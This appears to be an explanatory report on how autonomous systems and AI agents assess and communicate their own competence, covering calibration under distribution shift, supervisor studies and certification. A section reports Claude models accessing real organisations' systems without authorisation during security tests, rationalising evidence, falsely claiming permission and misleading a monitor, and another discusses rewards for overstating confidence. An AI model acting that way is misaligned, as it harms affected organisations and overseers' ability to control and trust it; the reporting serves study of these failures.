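Software agents in everyday use already decide when to ask for help, usually without an explicit threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty.

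| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
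| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these pauses would make sense even for an agent that was sure of its abilities. An agent without a password can't continue, however good its code is. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks where the agent should ask for confirmation because the action is irreversible and has serious consequences. The cost rule allows for this through E. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent needs a confidence of 0.999 to act. Other tasks contain contradictory instructions, which an agent should refuse and explain. A threshold for the agent's skill wouldn't help with those, because no result could satisfy the request.

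The interruptions also give some information about questions the agent should have asked. In nearly a third of them, people supplied context or corrections, so the agent had gone ahead without something they thought it needed. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, but they also more often let the agent work without approving each step. A new user who approves every action has less need to interrupt.

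Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself sorted the pauses and interruptions into categories. The figures don't include how often the agent's work was wrong when it went ahead without asking, which is the error rate a threshold is supposed to control.

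## When a system misjudges itself

The main objection to self-assessment is that a system's confidence estimate often has the same faults as the decision it rates. If the doughnut truck has an outdated map, its computer uses that map both to choose a route and to estimate how the route will go, so the estimate can't correct the mistake. A confidence value can also be wrong because the system's model leaves out a danger, because conditions have changed, or because training rewarded high confidence more than accurate confidence.

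### Dangers missing from the model

Israelsen and colleagues concede that a system can at best detect "whatever it is designed to look for". Suppose the truck's simulations predict that 2 percent of runs will fail, all because of the gang. The river also floods the bridge on 5 percent of mornings, but the model doesn't include the river. If a flood always ends the run, the real failure rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 percent. Running a million simulations instead of a hundred would make the 2 percent estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

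Their framework offers some protection because a low score for model validity is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. But all the scores rely largely on data from the system's own model of the task. The framework also assumes that perception works, so designers have to assess the cameras and other sensors separately. How to combine the two assessments is still an open question.

A model can become overconfident while its inputs still look normal. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict an accurate reference instrument's carbon monoxide readings from the signals of a cheap sensor beside it on an Italian city street. Each model gave a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. On held-out hours from before December 2004, the ranges did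 so 93 to 97 percent of the time. From December to March, the monthly figure for one model, a Gaussian process, was only 69 to 74 percent. Winter weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the link between its signals and the gas. The models had no input for the date or the sensor's age, and the signals still looked normal, with at most 1.6 percent of values on any one input outside the earlier range.

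The best remedy is to compare the system's forecasts with something outside its model, such as a reference instrument or a record of real deliveries. In the flood example, a dispatcher would expect 2 failures in 100 runs and see about 7. If the truck's estimate were right, 7 or more would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The count would show that the model was missing something, though not that the missing factor was the flood. Counting failures works only when they are common enough to count and minor enough to tolerate.

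DARPA's CAML programme asked its research teams for measures of how well a system assesses its own competence, according to Israelsen and colleagues. One was coverage, or whether the assessment captures every influence on competence. Others were whether it gets the effect of each influence right and whether it predicts the level of competence accurately. Coverage is probably the hardest to measure, because testers can't check for influences that nobody has thought of.

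### Calibration under distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use, can make even carefully calibrated confidence values inaccurate. One common way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the score it gives each option by a constant called the temperature. When there are two options and their scores differ by 4, the usual formula gives the higher one a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. If such answers are right only 88 percent of the time, the designer can set the temperature to 2, which lowers the confidence to 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. In fog, answers with the same scores might be right only 60 percent of the time, but the stated confidence would remain 0.88 because the temperature does not change.

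In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty by testing image classifiers under 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When digit classifiers received pictures that weren't digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

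Newer models have reduced the problem. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Models adapted from foundation models, which have already learned from huge collections of images, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them were the best overall. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data. But this sometimes made calibration on familiar images much worse, perhaps because it lowers confidence on all images.

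A correction fitted to clear images can be useless in bad conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, the calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.400 without such a correction, temperature scaling, and 0.403 with it. An ensemble helped somewhat, and replacing the last stage of the model with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) instead changes how the model learns, and reports lower calibration error than most other methods at every strength of image distortion.

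Losses are worst when a system has little or no experience of the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on the air-quality data and six other engineering problems, such as predicting the strength of old concrete from young samples. The table shows how often ranges with a 95 percent target contained the true value, averaged over the problems. A width of 100 percent would span every value in the dataset.

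| Method | Familiar conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group of cases | Severe shift | Average width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Conformal prediction, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
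| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the cases it answered | 36% |

The methods fail for different reasons. Decision trees repeat the last value they learned. Two tree-based models trained on buildings with up to 25 percent glazing predicted the same heating load, 22.8 kWh per square metre, for 40 percent glazing, when the true average was 25.4. A Gaussian process gives wider ranges for inputs farther from its training data, sometimes so wide that they are useless. On one problem, with default settings, its ranges contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full spread of values in the dataset. The ensemble's ranges tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough.

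Designers can't reliably choose settings for severe shift by testing on familiar data. Tuning that improved a method on familiar data tended to improve it under mild shift too, but the correlation between gains on familiar data and gains under severe shift was only 0.04.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and gives no answer when those cases provide too little support. Under severe shift, it gave no answer for 85 percent of cases on average. The answers it did give could still be wrong. It gave ranges for only 3 percent of the old concrete samples, and a third of those ranges missed the true strength. Giving no answer is still the best available remedy for a severe shift, because the old data contain almost no information about the errors to expect. However, a dispatcher then has to decide most unfamiliar runs without the truck's help.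 Adaptive thresholds can later bring the error rate back to its target, but they need results from the new conditions.

### One error in both the plan and the confidence

Repeating the calculation won't reveal that the truck's map is out of date. Catching the error takes another source of information, such as a camera that shows a gap where the map has a bridge.

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle 2 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.04 percent of cases. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy spray that blinds both, they both miss it in about 1 percent of cases, 25 times as often.

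The data used to check a system must also be separate from the data it learned from. Lawal and colleagues tested this with models that predict how long an aircraft engine will last. When the held-out readings for conformal prediction came from engines the model had partly learned from, its errors on those readings were too small and the ranges too narrow. With one method, the share of ranges that contained the true value on new engines fell from 96 to 90 percent, and from 90 to 78 percent in the worst-covered stage of engine life. Holding out whole engines avoids this problem.

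Using several models has a similar weakness, because models that have learned from the same data may agree on a wrong answer.

A surprise index can catch errors that the plan and the confidence estimate share, but it needs an independent source of data too. If the truck measures its progress by counting wheel turns, wheels spinning on ice look like normal driving. A satellite position fix would immediately show that the truck wasn't moving.

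### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and didn't specify which systems the models could access. A misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models failed to correct the false information people had given them.

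In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in response to only 1 percent of these outputs. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but the earlier context biased its interpretation.

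Bayes' theorem shows how an early conclusion can survive so much contrary evidence. Suppose a system starts out 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation, or odds of 19 to 1. An observation ten times as likely on the real internet should cut the odds to 1.9 to 1 (66 percent), and a second should cut them to 0.19 to 1 (16 percent). But if the system assumes that a good enough simulation would produce the same observations, the odds never change. Mythos 5 reasoned in much this way when it encountered real internet addresses and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

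The model's stated probabilities also shifted to fit what it was doing, so a threshold on them would give little protection. When Anthropic asked in one replay how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead given that estimate, it lowered the figure to 1 to 2 percent or less, without new evidence. More generally, when the model admitted that it might be doing harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time.

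Better evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. When Anthropic replayed one decision with clearer signs that the target system was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous notice that the system was real made the model abandon its original plan every time.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

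The models' explanations also misled the people and software checking them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) first treated three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company has since said that it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and the models' motivated reasoning. One of the company's automated monitors flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. A separate judge can therefore repeat a model's error if it accepts the model's account.

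Some remedies worked well in replays. A reminder of which systems were off limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. An internal research model had started looking for other targets after its assigned one went offline. When it was given a way to end the task without penalty, it did so within four steps every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task during its own incident, but the command didn't work.

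Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often. In simulated versions of the incidents, designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they described their surroundings as fake. Because the surroundings were fake, these tests can't show how often the models would mistake a real network for a fake one.

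### Rewards for overstating confidence

A system may gain by overstating its confidence if high confidence gives it more freedom. Suppose the truck's training gives it 1 point for each delivery, minus a Brier penalty for its forecast, and a run goes ahead only if the forecast is at least 0.8. If a run has a 0.6 chance of success, an honest forecast cancels it and earns nothing. A forecast of 0.8 gets the run approved and earns 0.6 − (0.2² + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 points on average. The Brier score encourages honesty only when the forecast has no other effect on the reward.

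The best remedy is to train the system by rewarding its forecast only for accuracy, and not for what the system is allowed to do as a result. CAML's measures made a similar separation, because they applied to systems that did not use their competence reports to improve their own performance.

Damani and colleagues have demonstrated part of this problem. They found that rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, even without an offer of more freedom. Israelsen and colleagues write that a system could in theory also exploit loopholes in the standard people use to judge its competence. This could happen by accident if the standard uses the same rewards the system already maximises.

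The Mythos 5 incident is some evidence that a model's answers depend on who will read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and in 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic found no definitive cause in the model's training. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a test wouldn't check for a violation, appeared in about 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for five models. They didn't become more common during training, which suggests that training didn't directly reward them. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

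### Silent failures in rules and self-assessments

Fixed rules can also fail without warning, as the 60-metre braking rule does on a wet road, but people can inspect a rule's boundary beforehand. Anyone who read the instructions for Anthropic's tests could have noticed that they didn't list the permitted systems, but nobody could have checked in advance what would make a model stop. The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

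In five of the seven engineering problems that Lawal and colleagues studied, severe shift meant that an input went past a known limit, such as concrete more than 28 days old. A one-line rule that refused such inputs would have caught all of these cases, while the 11 methods that always gave a range missed the true value more than half the time on these problems. A similar rule would have caught very little for the air-quality sensor in winter, because nearly all the readings stayed within their usual limits. A rule to recalibrate the sensor every autumn might have worked, but only if someone had known that winter would be a problem.

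Reading a rule also doesn't show whether the facts it assumes are true. The statement that the Claude models had no internet access was clear but false, and only a test of the connection would have shown this.

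## How confidence reports affect human supervisors

A confidence report is useful only if it helps the person who reads it make a better decision. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton et al., 2022) separates four steps. The robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot works out what the person intends and thinks. A truck may correctly compute a 70 percent chance of success, report this as "good", and still mislead a dispatcher who takes "good" to mean almost certain.

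Some of the earliest evidence comes from a flight-simulator experiment, published by McGuirl and Sarter in 2006, in which 30 instructor pilots used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half, who saw its confidence change during the flight, had fewer icing-related stalls (sudden losses of lift) and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The overall figure, like a single confidence value for every delivery, didn't help pilots decide whether to doubt the aid on a particular approach.

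### The study of 255 dispatchers

The largest experiment on computed reports used the doughnut truck. For a 2019 doctoral thesis, Israelsen recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw 40 randomly chosen delivery problems and approved or cancelled each run. One group saw no confidence report, while the others saw an outcome report, a solver report or both, in words instead of numbers. Participants earned money for approved runs that succeeded. They paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one if they cancelled.

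Israelsen and Ahmed describe the reports' effect as strong and positive on the total score, weaker on trust and negligible on decision time. According to Israelsen and colleagues, participants with both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. But that group had more information than the others, so the result doesn't show that participants understood how the outcome score depends on the planner.

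Israelsen and colleagues see the small effect on trust as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, and a large rise in trust would have suggested that simply getting a report reassured people. But a small average rise could also mean that most people paid little attention to the reports when they rated their trust. Stronger evidence would be people trusting the truck more on runs it was likely to complete and less on the rest. The higher scores suggest that their decisions, at least, followed this pattern.

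### Computed reports and random ones

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) added a control that can separate the effect of a report's content from the effect of receiving any report. Its 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a mostly hidden grid. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could steer, let the robot drive, switch between the two at any time or abort.

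Before some of the tasks, participants read a confidence report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The software computed the rating from 100 simulated runs for one group and chose one of five ratings at random for the other. Participants did not know which group they were in. They all also did a set of tasks without reports. Some robots drove well, while others often moved at random.

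Participants failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). But their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of √(19.8/904) = 0.15, which is usually considered small. The quality of the robot's driving mattered much more, with a V of 0.35.

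People aborted more tasks when they had a report, which may explain some of the reduction in failures. Aborting could be a sensible choice. Each task started with 5 points, and people lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move by hand. Letting the robot drive all the way therefore had a higher expected score than aborting only if its chance of success was above 40 percent.

Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their main tests of failures and trust, so those tests don't show how much of the benefit came from accurate content. The random reports did reveal how people use ratings, though. The researchers measured who was in control with

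control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves)/(all moves)

For example, 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the person give 0.5. People took more control when the rating was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better, and they tended to follow the rating whether or not it was accurate. An inaccurate self-assessment can therefore do harm. Each participant seems to have seen only about four reports, so those given random reports had little chance to notice that anything was wrong.

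Some of the computed reports may also have been inaccurate. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations used the good driving policy, but some robots then departed from it about half the time. Unless the software corrected for this, those robots' ratings were too optimistic, and the experiment may understate the value of accurate reports.

Good driving raised participants' trust by about one standard deviation. Computed reports raised it only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. The statistics also appear to count each questionnaire once for every task it covered, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The questionnaire asked about the robot's performance, and Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought only of its driving, not of how well it judged itself. Another of their papers, *‘I’m Confident This Will End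 Poorly’* (2022), does report increased trust in an online navigation study, along with better performance and better-informed choices of when to let the robot drive.

### People adopt the machine's confidence

A report can also change people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment with 120 decision tasks in which participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence stated by an AI they were working with. The effect continued, more weakly, when they later made decisions alone. It didn't depend on how accurate the participants were, and the researchers found no significant difference between the ways of sharing decisions that they tested. Real-time feedback reduced the effect.

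If an overconfident autonomous truck keeps reporting 90 percent confidence, its dispatcher may become surer of their own reading of the map without reading it more accurately. This matters when the dispatcher is supposed to catch the truck's mistakes. Telling the dispatcher promptly how each run ended could help, but a dispatcher who cancels a run never learns whether it would have succeeded.

The lasting effect could also make comparisons less clear in studies like the one by Conlon and colleagues, in which the same people worked with and without reports. People who started with the reports might still be influenced by them during the tasks without reports. The researchers randomised the order of the two sets, which balances this influence but doesn't remove it.

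### A physical robot that updates its report

In 2024, Conlon and colleagues used a real ground robot to demonstrate their method for reassessing competence during a task. The robot had to drive to a goal within 100 seconds. When it was partway there, someone put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, added the box to its model and ran new simulations, then reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over, steered around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed its competence, reported "very good confidence" and finished the journey.

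The demonstration consisted of 10 runs with different routes. The paper's first author supervised every run and knew what the reports meant and that a box would appear. The demonstration shows that the parts work together on a real machine, but not that an ordinary supervisor would respond correctly. Israelsen and colleagues cite the paper as a participant study with findings similar to those of the online experiments, but the paper leaves full studies with human participants to future work.

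Conlon has since run a study with 21 people and a live robot that updates its self-assessment while exploring an area. The aim was to find out whether the reports help people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes the study's purpose but gives no results.

### Scale and wording

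Israelsen and colleagues keep solver quality scores within fixed limits because arbitrarily large values can confuse users. The experiments used words instead of scores, but the meanings of those words have changed. The table shows the outcome scores that correspond to each rating, with the 2024 values converted from a scale of 0 to 1.

| Rating | Grid experiment, 2022 | Ground robot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
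| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below −0.5 |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 0.5 |

The 2025 aircraft study uses nearly the same limits as the ground robot. A score of 0.6 is "good" in the first experiment and "very good" in the later work. A supervisor who moved from the first system to a later one would think the later robot was more capable, even if both had the same score.

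The explanations can be wrong as well. Participants in the grid experiment were told that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. But the outcome score depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their probability. The robot lost 1 point per move, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 in a crater. Suppose it has an equal chance of reaching the goal after 35 moves, for 65 points, or falling into a crater after 15, for −115. With the truck's outcome formula, its score is (65 − 115)/(65 + 115) = −0.28, which counts as "bad". To score zero, in the middle of "fair", it would need a 64 percent chance of reaching the goal.

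In Aitken's original proposal, which Israelsen and Ahmed describe, zero has yet another meaning, total uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 50 of 100 realistic simulations has good evidence that its chances are even, while a robot with no data has no evidence about its chances. Using one word for both would hide this difference from the supervisor, who has to decide in the first case whether even odds are good enough, but in the second may want to collect some data first.

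Five ratings may also be more than people need. In the grid experiment, the significant differences in control were all between the two lowest ratings and the higher ones. Participants may have used the five ratings as two, one for driving themselves and one for letting the robot drive. A display with only two ratings would be simpler, but someone would have to choose the dividing line, and the right place for it depends on how serious a failure would be.

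### Timing and reasons for a change

A confidence report before a task helps a supervisor decide whether to start, and an update during it helps them decide whether to step in. But every update takes attention away from other work. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a rover on Mars should reassess itself at the first sign of trouble, while a food delivery robot in San Francisco should avoid delays from overcautious checks.

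Aircraft supervisors have less time to read a report and respond. Conlon and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to present self-assessments to people supervising such fast-moving machines. Many supervisors will also have little training. Soldiers need only 10 days of training to operate the Raven, a small surveillance drone, so a display that requires them to understand outcome scores is unlikely to suit them.

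When a rating drops from "very good" to "very bad", the supervisor also needs to know why. If a box is in the way, they can steer around it, but if the camera has failed, steering by video may be impossible. The ground robot's display had one rating for the expected outcome and another for how well the robot's observations matched its predictions. If the second rating fell, the supervisor would know that something unexpected had happened, but they would still need the video or another source to find out what.

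With designers' rules, the dispatcher can more easily see why confidence is low, for example because a table assigns a low value to fog. The separate indicators on Hutchins and colleagues' panel help in the same way. A system that computes its confidence could look for the reason by repeating its simulations without the box, then without the wind, and so on, but each repeat would take about as long as the original assessment.

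### Learning when to rely on a report

A fixed rule is also easier to learn, which can become a problem when conditions change. Suppose a table rates all small maps "very good", and 27 of the first 30 runs on them succeed. The dispatcher reasonably stops checking these runs closely. The gang then buys faster motorcycles, and four of the next eight runs fail. The overall record is still 31 out of 38, or 82 percent, and the table still shows "very good".

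A computed rating could drop before the first of those failures if the truck's model includes the new speed. But the dispatcher may take longer to learn what each rating means. Over 40 runs, five equally common ratings would appear eight times each. If a rating's true success rate is 80 percent, the standard error after eight runs is 14 percentage points, so the dispatcher could easily mistake that rate for 90 percent. Printing the observed success rate beside each rating would help if someone kept it up to date.

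None of these experiments directly compares computed reports with a good set of rules written by designers. The hand-set indicator that Kaniarasu and colleagues tested helped people, but the study had no computed values to compare it with. McGuirl and Sarter compared changing confidence with a single overall figure, which is much cruder than a table with separate entries for different conditions. Random reports can show whether accuracy matters, but they don't represent the rules a designer would write.

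The study of 255 dispatchers also can't show whether the computation was necessary, because it compared the computed report with no report. Suppose that 20 of the 40 runs have a 90 percent chance of success and the other 20 have a 30 percent chance. A success adds 1 to the score, a capture subtracts 3 and a cancellation subtracts 0.5. Approving every run gives an average score of -24, while approving only the safer runs and cancelling the rest gives 2. A dispatcher could make those choices from a computed report, or from a simple rule such as "cancel if the gang starts near the truck's route" if the rule picks out the same runs.

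A direct test would give one group the computed ratings and another a designer's table, with the same words on both displays. After 20 runs, the researchers could make the gang faster without telling either group. They would need to run the test with a truck that can detect the change and again with one that can't, because the computed ratings should have an advantage only in the first case.

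## Testing, certifying and combining the two approaches

Before a dispatcher relies on a confidence value, testers have to show that it is accurate enough to use. For a designer's table, software can confirm that every listed combination of conditions has exactly one entry and that the truck looks up the right one. It can't confirm that the designers listed every condition that matters, or that the entries are accurate. If the table gives small maps a confidence of 0.9, testers still have to find out whether about nine in ten runs on small maps succeed.

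Testers can't check a self-assessment entry by entry, because the truck may compute a different value for every map, starting position and deadline. They have to sample many contexts and compare the values with the results. For runs rated about 0.8, it takes about 250 runs to measure the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Runs with other ratings need their own tests.

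Updates also take more work to test. Changing one table entry affects only the runs that use it, while retraining the truck's model of the gang can change every confidence value the truck computes. If an update changes only the confidence calculation, testers can recompute the values for old runs with known results, as long as the new software wasn't trained on them. If the update also changes how the truck drives, testers need new runs, because the old results no longer show what the truck would do.

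### Trials needed for a 99 percent claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that the truck completes at least 99 percent of its deliveries. If the real rate is exactly 99 percent, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough runs to make such a streak unlikely for any truck at or below that rate:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

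They therefore need 299 runs without a failure. If they want to allow one failure, they have to plan for 473 runs from the start, because adding runs after a failure would give a bad truck extra chances to pass. Even a truck with a real success rate of 99.9 percent would fail the 299-run test about a quarter of the time.

The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2 percent of runs are in fog, 299 runs will include about six foggy ones. A truck that fails half its foggy runs and no others still has an overall success rate of 99 percent. A claim about fog needs 299 independent runs in fog, so they can't all take place on the same foggy morning.

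Self-assessment allows a narrower claim, for example that 99 percent of the runs the truck rates above 0.95 succeed. If 40 percent of runs get such a rating, testers have to present the truck with about 750 runs to collect 299 that qualify. They should also report the 40 percent figure, since a truck could pass by rating only the easiest runs above 0.95.

### The four criteria of the DARPA programme

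DARPA created its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in response to the difficulty of testing learning systems in advance. StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a copy of the 2019 call for proposals, describes traditional verification as "increasingly unrealistic for end users". According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA did not want handcrafted solutions for particular applications and planned to test the accuracy of a machine's statements rather than people's impressions of them. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* (2019) lists driverless ground resupply vehicles among the possible test platforms. DARPA awarded four contracts worth $20.9 million in total.

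According to Israelsen and colleagues, the programme's four criteria cover different aspects of a self-assessment. BAE Systems, one of the contractors, published scores from its second year.

| Criterion | Question | Possible test for the truck | BAE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competence? | Change conditions one at a time and see whether the truck identifies each one that matters | Over 95% |
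| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | Compare the predicted and actual effects of rain | 90%, or 100% for a looser prediction |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | Calculate the Brier score over many runs | 80% for a summary, 99% in full detail |
| Reliability | Does the system keep to its stated level? | Count how often it meets the user's requirement | None given |

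*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a BAE experiment in which a neural network estimated the distance to obstacles from images of a simulated road. A car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images with different weather and light, and trained the network on half of them. Separate software learned which conditions affected the network and predicted how well the network would do.

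The fidelity scores are the most relevant to the choice between tables and computed values. The software scored 80 percent when it had to summarise its predictions over a few combinations of conditions, as a short table does, and 99 percent when it could assess each case using all the conditions it had learned. Planer and Sierchio say they used the Brier score, for which lower is better, but they don't explain how they converted it to these percentages.

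Coverage is easier to measure in a simulator than on a road, because testers know which conditions they varied. The correctness scores measure how well the software predicted the network's "strategy", meaning a typical pattern of internal activity. The software predicted the exact strategy 90 percent of the time and scored 100 percent on predicting how likely each strategy was.

Reliability differs from fidelity because a truck can predict its failures perfectly and still fail too often. Planer and Sierchio give the example of requiring a car to detect 99 percent of obstacles in time when it is sunny. To be 95 percent confident that the car meets this requirement, testers would need it to detect 299 independent obstacles in sunshine, all in time.

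### A backup controller that ignores confidence

Trials alone can't support very strong safety claims. Showing that a truck crashes on fewer than one run in a million would take almost 3 million runs without a crash. With runtime assurance, fewer claims depend on trials. A simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly takes over whenever the main system is about to break a fixed safety condition, regardless of how confident the main system is.

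Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. F-16 fighters use a similar idea to protect their pilots. Software predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The delivery truck's backup controller could be designed only to brake. At 20 metres per second on a wet road, the truck needs 76.7 metres to stop. If the monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the truck can travel another 2 metres between measurements, so the backup has to take over when the obstacle is 78.7 metres away. The truck then brakes even if the route planner is 99.9 percent sure that the road is clear.

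Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the braking controller and the switch, which are far simpler than the planner. Those proofs depend on assumptions too. On ice, the monitor would intervene too late, just as the 60-metre rule does on a wet road. The proofs also assume that stopping is safe, which it isn't on a railway crossing.

### Checking whether a proof still applies

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues object that monitors with fixed margins don't account for noisy or missing inputs. They propose combining a safety proof made at design time with confidence computed during use. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. Monitors then estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and the software combines these estimates into one confidence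 value.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle started from a state the proof covers, that it responds to commands as the model predicts, and that its measurements are accurate to within a set error. A broken assumption matters only in some situations. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it may have missed one, but an error in measuring an obstacle's distance can't affect it. Including only the relevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. (The printed formula swaps two of them. It checks for false alarms when the vehicle has detected nothing and for missed obstacles when it has detected one, the opposite of what the text explains.)

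Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) developed and tested the method in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They divide the possible starting states and model settings into small regions and use verification software to find the regions where the system is provably safe. They correct each monitor with Platt calibration. The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their values, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

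Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives the chance that both assumptions hold only if they fail independently. If one cause, such as murky water, tends to break both, that chance can be as high as 0.8, so 0.72 is too cautious, although the paper suggests the opposite. A shared cause is dangerous when safety requires only one of two sensors to work, because it could reduce the chance of safety from 0.98 (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) to 0.9.

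The proof also limits how wrong the combined value can be:

calibration error for safety ≤ calibration error for the assumptions + e

Here e is an upper bound on how often the system stays safe even though an assumption has failed. These cases only make the confidence too low. The system is always safe when the assumptions hold, so the combined value can overstate safety only if it overstates the chance that they hold.

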